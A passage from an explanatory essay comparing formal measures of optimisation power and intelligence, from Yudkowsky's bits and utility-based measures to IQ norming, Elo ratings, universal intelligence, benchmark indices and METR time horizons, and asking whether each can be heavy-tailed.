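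The choice of default also changes the gap between agents' scores. Suppose one agent achieves an outcome of 146 and another achieves 171. Under a normal default with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, they score about 10 and 20 bits. If the standard deviation is 30 instead, they score about 4 and 7 bits, so the gap shrinks from about 10 bits to 3.

The choice of default distribution can determine whether bits have a heavy tail across agents. Suppose agents' outcomes have an exponential tail. If the default is also exponential, bits are proportional to the outcome, and their tail is thin. If the default is normal, bits grow roughly with the square of the outcome's distance from the median. The chance that an agent exceeds b bits then falls like e^(−c√b), where c is a positive constant, so the same agents' bits have a heavy tail.

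Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and presents the measure as an ideal to approximate. The ideal can help us think clearly about optimisation, but we can't use it to work out the shape of a tail unless we have independent grounds for choosing the default.

### Measures that use utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but both cases score 0.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure based on utility, a number assigned to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Utility is measured on an interval scale, so its unit and zero point are arbitrary.

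Their utility-weighted variant replaces the probability p with a share of utility. We subtract the worst outcome's utility from each outcome's utility and calculate the default average of the results. The score is −log₂ of the fraction of this average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the scale or zero point of utility doesn't affect the score.

The variant doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. The worst of the three outcomes contributes nothing to the average, so the top two always contribute all of it, and the second-best outcome scores 0 bits in both cases.

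The score also depends on the worst conceivable outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but their verbal definition implies that the score should rise. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the real ones become almost equally good by comparison, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's −log₂ p, which is the variant's upper limit. If the default distribution of utility has an infinite mean, the fraction is undefined.

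In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth instead treats optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state, using a code that gives better states shorter descriptions. If we assign each state a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility, the ideal description length is −log₂ of that probability. This equals a constant minus u, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit.

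This makes the number of bits depend on an arbitrary choice of utility scale. If four states have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, moving from the worst to the best saves 3 bits. Utilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6 represent the same preferences, but the same move then saves 6 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that Wentworth's equivalence between saving bits and raising utility is correct but isn't a useful way to measure optimisation. The number of bits saved has a limit only if utility does, and it is heavy-tailed across agents only if utility is.

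### The impossibility result

In a follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted in a measure. An action leads to a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and the measure compares this with the default distribution. Six of the requirements are precise:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
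2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the score.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. The score of a gamble between two distributions is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities in the gamble.

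They also wanted the measure to be interesting, in the sense that it should tell us something that expected utility doesn't. They proved that a measure meets the six precise requirements only if it has the form

(expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / unit,

where the unit is a positive amount of utility that depends only on the default distribution and the utility function. The gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes would be one possible unit. Any measure that meets all six requirements is therefore expected utility on a particular scale.

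This rules out a measure that has all six properties and is as distinct from utility as Claude Shannon's measure of information is from probability. It doesn't rule out measures that lack one of the properties. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also say that some clever choice of unit might still be interesting, though they call the result moderately strong evidence against this. If we require all six properties and fix the default and utility function, optimisation power is heavy-tailed exactly when expected utility is.

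Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements. If eight outcomes with utilities from 1 to 8 are equally likely by default, the expected utility is 4.5. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has the same expected utility, but it scores an average of 1.5 bits, because the best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A guaranteed utility of 5 has a higher expected utility but scores only 1 bit.

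One reader questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, even if it brings in less money, so it isn't obvious why the robbery should count as less optimisation. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. The requirements are reasonable for a measure of benefit but not for a measure of difficulty, which is what counting bits was meant to provide.

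### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematics of agency, suggested a measure that meets the first five requirements but not the sixth. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An action that changes the world a lot for a small benefit scores low, because a smaller change would have achieved the same benefit.

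*Optimisation Measures* measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome has probability p(x) by default and q(x) after the action, the divergence is

Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)).

The measure is zero if the distributions are the same, and 3 bits if one of eight equally likely outcomes becomes certain. Actions that reduce expected utility get a negative score based on the smallest change that would undo the loss.

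The table compares the measures for eight equally likely outcomes worth 1 to 8. The description-length column gives the bits saved compared with the default average.

| Result of the action | Yudkowsky | Utility-weighted | Description length | Least disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 for certain | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 for certain | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
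| Coin toss between 8 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making the second-best outcome, worth 7, certain scores only 1 bit on the least-disturbance measure, because a gamble that usually gives 8 and sometimes less has the same average and is closer to the default. The maximum score, as with Yudkowsky's measure, is −log₂ of the default probability of the best outcome.

The measure breaks down if we extend it to an infinite set of outcomes and the default distribution of utility is heavy-tailed. Take the Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 and a median of 100, and suppose an action raises average utility by 100. We could achieve the same gain by adding a 1 in 20,000 chance of a random outcome above a million, because these outcomes average two million. This changes the default by at most 0.0014 bits. With outcomes above a billion, a chance of 1 in 20 million is enough, and the change is at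 most 0.0000024 bits. We can make the change as small as we like by raising the threshold further, so the score for any finite gain is zero. The same happens for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, because the number of bits needed to reach an extreme outcome can grow more slowly than its utility.

### Goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, consider an agent's behaviour instead of the outcome. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that the agent pursues a certain goal instead of acting at random. We calculate it in three steps:

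1. For each achievable level of success, find the most random behaviour that reaches it.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the agent does. The accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's actual choices.
3. Subtract the accuracy of predicting that all actions are equally likely.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an accuracy of −0.50 and the random one −0.69, using natural logarithms. The difference is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its consistent failure is just as unlikely to be an accident.

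The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility. It can't be negative, and its upper limit is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so a hundred choices between two options allow at most 100 bits. Because of this limit, the score can't be heavy-tailed across agents on a fixed task, and a very high total requires many decisions or many options. The score also reflects consistency more than skill, since a mouse that chooses correctly between two directions scores as much as an engineer who chooses correctly between two bridge designs.

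### The search efficiency of living things

The measures so far concern the result or the behaviour, and none of them includes the cost of the search. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of biological intelligence based on cost. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(average cost of a random search / average cost to the organism).

Efficiency can be measured by the use of time, energy or another resource. An organism that does no better than a random search has a K of 0, and each additional unit makes it ten times as efficient. One unit equals 3.32 bits. If a search has several independent stages whose efficiency ratios multiply, their K values add. The random search must face the same physical limits and resource requirements as the organism, because handicapping it would make the organism look more intelligent than it is.

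Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in about 100 seconds. They estimate that random movement would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. This makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times as efficient as random movement, which gives a K of about 2.2 to 2.3. An alternative formula halves the time for the random search, which lowers K by 0.3.

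The result also depends on the distance to the food. In the paper's formula, the time for random movement grows with the square of the distance, while the time for direct movement grows in proportion to it. If the food were ten times as far away and the amoeba could still follow the trail, the ratio would be ten times as large and K would be about 3.2, although the amoeba would be no more capable.

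Their other case is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride destroys the head, but after 37 days in the chemical most worms have a new one that tolerates it. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new head and a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find the right combination of ten of these genes, which gives 5.6 × 10^27 possibilities. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10^20 years. The worm is therefore about 10^21 times as efficient as this search, with a K of about 21, or 70 bits. One sentence in the paper has "ten-billion-fold" instead, which doesn't match the calculation.

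Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative because many more genes could be involved, but other assumptions raise the worm's K. If five genes were enough instead of ten, K would be about 8.6. If a million of the ten-gene combinations worked, K would be about 15. The comparison also assumes that a random search learns nothing from partly right combinations, and it counts any useful responses that evolution had already built into the worm's cells as part of the worm's performance. The amoeba's K is uncertain by a few tenths, whereas the worm's could easily be wrong by ten or more.

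On the logarithmic scale, the worm scores about ten times as high as the amoeba. Without the logarithm, its ratio is more than a billion billion times as large, and the average of the two ratios is almost exactly half the worm's. Two organisms are too few to show how K is distributed, but even a thin tail in K could produce an extremely heavy tail in the ratio. If K were exponentially distributed across organisms with a mean of 2, the ratio would follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.22.

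The logarithm is the natural choice for adding up the stages of a search. The plain ratio would be better for measuring the search effort saved, but most of that saving is hypothetical, because no worm would ever have searched for 10^20 years.

Comparing agents on the same task avoids much of the difficulty. If one worm takes 37 days and another takes 18.5, K is 0.3 higher for the second, however long the random search would take, because that time cancels out. The plain ratio is then proportional to each worm's speed, so its distribution across worms has the same tail as their speeds. Researchers could measure this by timing the worms, without specifying a random search.

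## IQ, chess ratings and formal definitions of intelligence

The most familiar measures of human ability have no natural unit or true zero, unlike the time a worm takes to regrow its head. An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population, and a chess rating reflects how often a player beats other players. Theorists have also proposed definitions of intelligence that apply to any agent, including machines.

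### How test makers produce an IQ score

IQ was originally a quotient. Psychologists divided a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does equally well) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average sixteen-year-old therefore had an IQ of 160. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that test makers now fit IQ to a normal curve instead.

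*Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes how this works for an online test, and adds that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale uses the same method:

1. Give the test to a large sample and divide the people into five-year age groups.
2. Rank the raw scores within each group. A raw score may be a number of correct answers or a completion time.
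3. Convert each rank to a percentile.
4. Find the value with the same percentage of cases below it on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This value is the scaled score.

Someone who does better than 84% of their age group therefore scores 115, whatever their raw score was. The table shows two imaginary tests that count problems solved per hour. Results on the first are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and results on the second are lognormal.

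| IQ | People who score higher | Problems per hour, first test | Problems per hour, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 | 12 | 27 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 14 | 74 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 16 | 201 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 18 | 546 |

The best person in 31,600 solves 1.8 times as many problems as the median person on the first test and 55 times as many on the second, but has an IQ of 160 on both. The fourth step would give IQ scores a thin tail even if the raw scores had an infinite mean, so the bell curve of IQ scores is not evidence about the distribution of ability.

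Many tests apply the procedure twice. *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* normalised the score on each part of a test battery, added the results, then ranked and normalised the sums. The second round removes any departure from the normal curve that the addition produced.

*Continuous norming of psychometric tests* explains why test makers don't just report percentiles. Percentiles are not a linear function of raw scores, so further calculations with them can give biased results. This also applies to normalised IQ scores, unless the raw scores were already normally distributed.

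Test makers can also rescale raw scores without ranking them. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, distinguishes transformations that impose a shape on the distribution from linear ones, which set the mean and standard deviation but keep the shape. The tail of linearly scaled IQ scores does contain information, but mainly about the test. The same group of people will score close to the maximum if most questions are easy, while a few of them will stand out far above the rest if most are hard.

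### Why IQ 160 is not 1.6 times IQ 100

In an online debate about how widely human ability varies, one participant calculated that a person four standard deviations above average is 60% better than the average person, because an IQ of 160 is 1.6 times the average of 100. By the same reasoning, the most able person alive, at about 6.4 standard deviations above average, would be about twice as able as the average person.

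These ratios depend on the choice of 100 as the mean and 15 as the standard deviation. Psychologists also use T-scores, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Wechsler's scaled scores, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The same ability, four standard deviations above the mean, would give 1.8 times the average T-score and 2.2 times the average scaled score. On a scale with a mean of zero, the ratio would be undefined.

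*A Misuse of IQ Scores* points out that differences between IQ scores are also hard to interpret if the scores are only ordinal. In the table's second test, a 15-point rise from 100 to 115 represents 17 more problems per hour, while the same rise from 145 to 160 represents 345 more.

A count of something real has a true zero, but people can still disagree about whether to compare counts by their differences or their ratios. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human group needed 138. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys and 622 more than the best group, so the two gaps look similar. But the best group learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, while the children learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys.

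### Departures from the normal curve

We can test whether intelligence is normally distributed only by using scores that haven't been scaled to fit a normal curve. In a 1963 paper, the British psychologist Cyril Burt concluded that very high and very low scores are both more common than a normal curve predicts. His figures are weak evidence, because after his death in 1971 critics accused him of inventing data in his studies of twins, and scholars still disagree about how far to trust his work.

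There is a good independent reason to expect an excess at the low end. Down's syndrome, some rare mutations and brain injuries can each greatly lower ability, which violates the central limit theorem's condition that no single effect dominates. Psychologists know of no single cause that raises ability as much.

The high end of the IQ scale is difficult to measure because so few people are there. A normal curve predicts that about 32 people in a million score above 160. If researchers found 64, the tail could be heavier than normal, or the test's scoring table could give scores that are 2.5 points too high at the top, since a normal curve predicts about twice as many people above 157.5 as above 160.

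Such an error is easy to make. If an age group contains 200 people and we place the top scorer halfway between the 99.5th and 100th percentiles, that person's IQ is 142. With 2,000 people, the same method gives the top scorer 152. To award higher scores, a test maker has to combine age groups or extend the curve beyond the data, which usually means assuming the shape of the tail.

### Item response theory

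Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of a rank. In its simplest version, each person has an ability θ and each question, or item, has a difficulty b. The chance that the person answers correctly is a logistic function of the difference:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. An analyst chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable.

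The model predicts that the ratio of two people's odds of success is the same on every item, which can be tested. Suppose two people have abilities of 0 and 1. On an easy item with a difficulty of −2, their chances of success are 88% and 95%. On a hard item with a difficulty of 2, their chances are 12% and 27%. The second person's odds are 2.7 times the first person's on both items. If the data fit the model, a one-unit difference in ability always means 2.7 times the odds, regardless of how many people have each level of ability. The formula doesn't require abilities to follow a normal curve.

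The model therefore partly escapes the problem with IQ, but its scale is not the only one that fits the data. If we define A = e^θ and D = e^b, the same model becomes

P(correct) = A/(A + D).

As with conjoint measurement, the additive and multiplicative versions make identical predictions. If θ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then A is lognormal, and a one-in-a-million person has 116 times the median A and 116 times the median person's odds of solving any given item. The odds are heavy-tailed across people, θ is thin-tailed, and the probability of solving the item is bounded.

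Extreme abilities are as hard to estimate as success rates near 100%, because a perfect score gives no finite estimate of θ. Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming that ability is normally distributed in the population. When a test has few hard items, this assumption largely determines the estimated tail.

Analysts can also reintroduce the normal curve when they report results. *Advancing Pediatric Cognitive Health* estimated the abilities of Colombian children and adolescents, then predicted each child's ability from demographic information. It divided the difference between the estimate and the prediction by the standard deviation of such differences, and converted the result to a percentile using a normal curve. For example, a child 1.25 standard deviations above the prediction is at the 89th percentile. Unlike ranking, this doesn't force the data into a normal shape, but the percentiles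 are wrong if the differences are not normal.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

This is the logistic function of item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. One unit of θ corresponds to about 174 rating points. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. With K = 20, a player rated 1,000 who beats one rated 1,200 gains 15 points, because the expected score was 0.24. A loss would have lowered the player's rating by about 5 points.

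We can treat E/(1 − E) as the odds in favour of the stronger player. It equals 10^(d/400), so every 400 points of rating difference multiply the odds by ten.

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 0.997 |
| 1,850 | 42,000 to 1 | 0.99998 |

The rating formula sets no upper limit, but chess itself may impose one. Suppose a strong player draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect player's expected score is then 0.95, which corresponds to a rating gap of 512 points. No player could be further ahead of the strong player, however much computing power they had.

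### How far is Magnus Carlsen from the median player?

In the online debate, one participant claimed that the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb" one. Another suggested ratings of roughly 0 for a player who makes random moves, 1,000 for the median chess player and 2,850 for Carlsen. On that scale, the gap between Carlsen and the median player is only 1.85 times the gap between the median player and the random one.

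The first participant replied that every 400 points multiply the expected score by ten. By this reasoning, the lower gap of 1,000 points multiplies it by 10^2.5, or 316, and the upper gap of 1,850 points multiplies it by 10^4.625, or about 42,000. The upper gap is then 133 times as large as the lower one.

These figures are correct for the odds but not for the expected score, which can't exceed 1. A player who starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points goes from an expected score of 0.5 to 0.91, not to 5. In 100,000 games, the median player would expect about 99,685 points against the random mover, and Carlsen about 99,998 against the median player. The stronger player's score is only 0.3% higher in the second match, while the weaker player's score is 133 times lower, at 2.4 points instead of 315.

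Odds are a legitimate unit, but they don't support the claim about gaps, because we combine gaps by multiplying their odds. A player as far above the median player as the median player is above the random mover would have a rating of 2,000, and a player the same distance above that would have 3,000. Carlsen's rating is lower than 3,000, so the gap that is supposedly 133 times as large is less than twice the smaller one. The second participant therefore preferred rating points, which add up when we combine gaps.

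The participant who favoured odds also believed that Carlsen is closer to the best achievable play than to the median player. Ratings give this view some support. By one estimate, the chess program Stockfish 15 has a rating of about 3,620, which would put Carlsen 71% of the way from the median player to Stockfish, although nobody has calibrated computer ratings precisely against human ones. But if we measure players by their odds against the median player, as the participant favoured, Carlsen scores about 42,000 and Stockfish about 3.5 million, so Carlsen is only 1.2% of the way there.

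The population matters as well. Most people don't play chess, so the median person and the worst may both fail to make legal moves. The second participant guessed that if everybody played casually for a month, the median rating would be about 800.

The larger odds are also an extrapolation. Carlsen would have to play about 42,000 games against a median player to lose one point on average, so nobody has checked the figure directly. It comes from linking many matches between players of similar strength and assuming that the odds multiply along the chain.

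If the ratings of a group of players are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300, their odds of beating the median player are lognormally distributed, and the top 1% of players have 27% of the group's total odds. But this share has no clear meaning, because the sum of different players' odds doesn't correspond to anything in chess. Ten players who each have 10 to 1 odds against some opponent don't together make a player with 100 to 1 odds. Prize money and games won can be meaningfully added up, but how heavy-tailed their distributions are would depend on the tournament's rules as well as on skill.

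### Universal intelligence

After surveying about 70 informal definitions, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a job. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

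The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125, or about 0.59. Simple environments dominate the sum. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a billion, so mastering it hardly changes the score.

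Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that all scores lie in a closed interval strictly inside the range from 0 to 1. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because one of the environments always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives a reward of 0. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score by maximising the weighted sum. An agent that minimises the sum gets the lowest.

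Universal intelligence is therefore never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and it has little room for a heavy tail in the practical sense. If the average agent scored 0.5, the top 1% could have at most 2% of the total. Dividing 1 by an agent's distance from the top of the interval would remove the limit, because computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, as Leike and Hutter prove. But the definition doesn't specify a population of agents, so it doesn't determine the tail on this scale either.

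Scores also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs we use to measure complexity. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits, but a change of 20 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct machines that give bizarre results. In one example environment, the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. If the machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action. For any version of AIXI, they can find a machine on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. They can also choose a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the top. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

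Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which we would need to rule them out. One suggestion is to accept only machines that have a short translation into some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard.

Legg and Veness expected a fairly natural machine to be good enough for a useful test. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, used them as environments and averaged the agents' rewards. They ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. Rewards run from −100 to +100, so scores on this practical version are bounded too. The choice of language still affects the scores. A language designed for processing lists, for example, would give more weight to environments built around lists, and an agent could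 raise its score by specialising in them.

### Comparing agents without scoring them

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a numerical score. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. If one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Using a single environment would avoid cycles but make a poor test, because an agent could memorise the right actions for that environment and ignore its observations.

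Alexander avoids both problems by using an infinite list of environments and an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of environments win an election. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, the overlap of two winning sets wins, and for every set, either it or the set of all other environments wins. It follows that for any two agents, exactly one of A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal is true, and that there are no cycles. Ultrafilters that don't reduce to a single decisive environment exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly, so the comparison is useful in theory but can't serve as a practical test.

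An agent that earns 10,000 more reward than its rival in an environment gets the same vote as one that earns 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment, so the size of the difference is arbitrary.

Alexander compares this with Elo ratings, which also ignore how convincingly a player wins. But Elo ratings give more than an order, because the same two players can meet many times with different results, and how often each wins shows how far apart they are. Alexander's agents and environments involve no chance, so his method only shows which agent wins the election. An agent that is barely better gets the same result as one that is vastly better. Because the comparison is purely ordinal, the question of whether intelligence has a heavy tail has no answer under it.

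### Intelligence as a ratio

Two definitions from 2026 divide what a system achieves by what it uses. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, where outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. C(S) is the length of the system's complete description, including its program and data. The table uses base-2 logarithms and bits.

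| System | log₂ N | Description length | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate with one output bit | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Lookup table of 100 products | 6.6 | 700 | 0.0095 |
| Lookup table of 10,000 products | 13.3 | 70,000 | 0.00019 |
| Multiplication program, 1-digit numbers | 6.6 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| Multiplication program, 100-digit numbers | 664 | 800 | 0.83 |
| Multiplication program, 10,000-digit numbers | 66,400 | 800 | 83 |

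Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger lookup table, apparently because of a switch to base-10 logarithms. This doesn't affect the argument, which is that a table has to store every new answer, so its density falls towards zero as the table grows. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density increases without limit. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its density grows in this way.

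The density has no overall ceiling, but it has one for any fixed range of problems, because the number of possible outputs is then finite and no system can be shorter than the shortest program that produces them. Systems that can all multiply 100-digit numbers differ in density only because their descriptions have different lengths. Choi estimates that the human brain contains about 10^14 bits, so on multiplication alone, the 800-bit program would have more than 100 billion times the density of a person with pencil and paper.

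Choi attributes the brain's low density to its breadth and treats unlimited growth, rather than density itself, as the sign of intelligence. By that standard, a multiplication program, a language model and a human brain all count as intelligent. The test gives a yes-or-no result for each domain, so it doesn't produce a distribution whose tail we could study. It also doesn't require correct answers, because Choi treats correctness as a separate question.

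Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from physics. Intelligence is

χ = W_causal / I_irr.

I_irr is the amount of information that the agent processes irreversibly, for example by erasing a memory. Fagan measures it in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. W_causal is the physical work that the agent causes in its surroundings, measured as the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened if it had stayed passive. A second version counts only work that serves a specified goal:

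χ_goal = W_goal / I_irr.

Neither formula has an upper limit. The ratio can become very large in two ways. First, a small action can release a lot of energy, as in Fagan's example of flipping a single bit that triggers a large automated system. If one person presses a button that releases a thousand joules and another presses an identical button that releases a billion, their χ values differ by a factor of a million even if their brains do the same thing. The tail of χ may therefore reflect how energy is distributed in the world rather than how agents differ.

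Second, the denominator can be close to zero, which can give χ a heavy tail, just as very slow workers give completion times a heavy tail. Choi's ratio avoids this because a description can't be shorter than one bit. χ is undefined when the denominator is exactly zero.

The version without a goal, W_causal, can also be negative. For example, a firefighter who puts out a fire reduces the energy released compared with doing nothing. Specifying a goal can correct the sign, but the amount of work still depends on the size of the fire, so we would have to give two firefighters the same fire to compare them fairly.

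## Benchmark scores, time horizons and other measures of AI capability

Researchers can give AI systems the same tasks, which they can rarely do with people in real careers. They report the results in several units, only some of which have an upper limit.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Such a score can't exceed 100%, so its distribution is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

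The limit also distorts the apparent rate of progress. Suppose a system's ability rises by one unit a year on the logistic scale of item response theory. On a benchmark of equally hard tasks, its score might go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 15 percentage points to 23 and then shrinks to 7, although ability rises at a constant rate.

Scores on many benchmarks are now close to the top of this curve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. On a 200-question benchmark, a system that scores 99.5% fails a quarter as often as one that scores 98%, but it gets one question wrong instead of four, and that difference could easily be luck.

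Two systems can also reach the same score in different ways. One might solve the same 90 of 100 tasks every time and never the other ten. Another might have a 90% chance of solving each task. Both average 90%, but if each gets a second try at the tasks it failed, the first stays at 90% and the second averages 99%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. It gives each system m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's predicted score is

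1/(1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b))).

This is the formula of item response theory with an added slope that determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two systems that share no benchmark can still be compared if other systems link their benchmarks, much as chains of games link chess players who have never met.

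The scores don't determine the index's unit or zero point, so Epoch has to choose them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the index isn't tied to any outside quantity. This lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret.

The index has no upper limit, although every score that goes into it does. In practice, Epoch needs benchmarks that the best systems still partly fail, because a system with full marks on every benchmark would have no finite estimate. As with other logistic scales, one could exponentiate every C and D and rewrite the formula to match. The predictions would stay the same, but a thin-tailed distribution across systems could become heavy-tailed.

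### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

The calculation has four steps:

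1. Pay professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Run the AI system several times on every task. The original work used about eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the results. If p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

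   ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) = α − β log₂ t.

4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The left-hand side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

If α is 6, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^10, or 1,024 minutes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, and the 80% horizon is about 207 minutes. Raising α from 6 to 6.6 doubles the 50% horizon.

The fourth step introduces an unbounded and possibly heavy-tailed quantity, the time horizon. The horizon is an exponential function of ability, α, which is on a scale like Epoch's. If systems share the same β, normally distributed α values therefore give lognormal horizons, and an exponential tail in α gives horizons a Pareto tail.

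METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do a professional's day of work. The tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, and the people METR timed were new to the task, like a recent hire.

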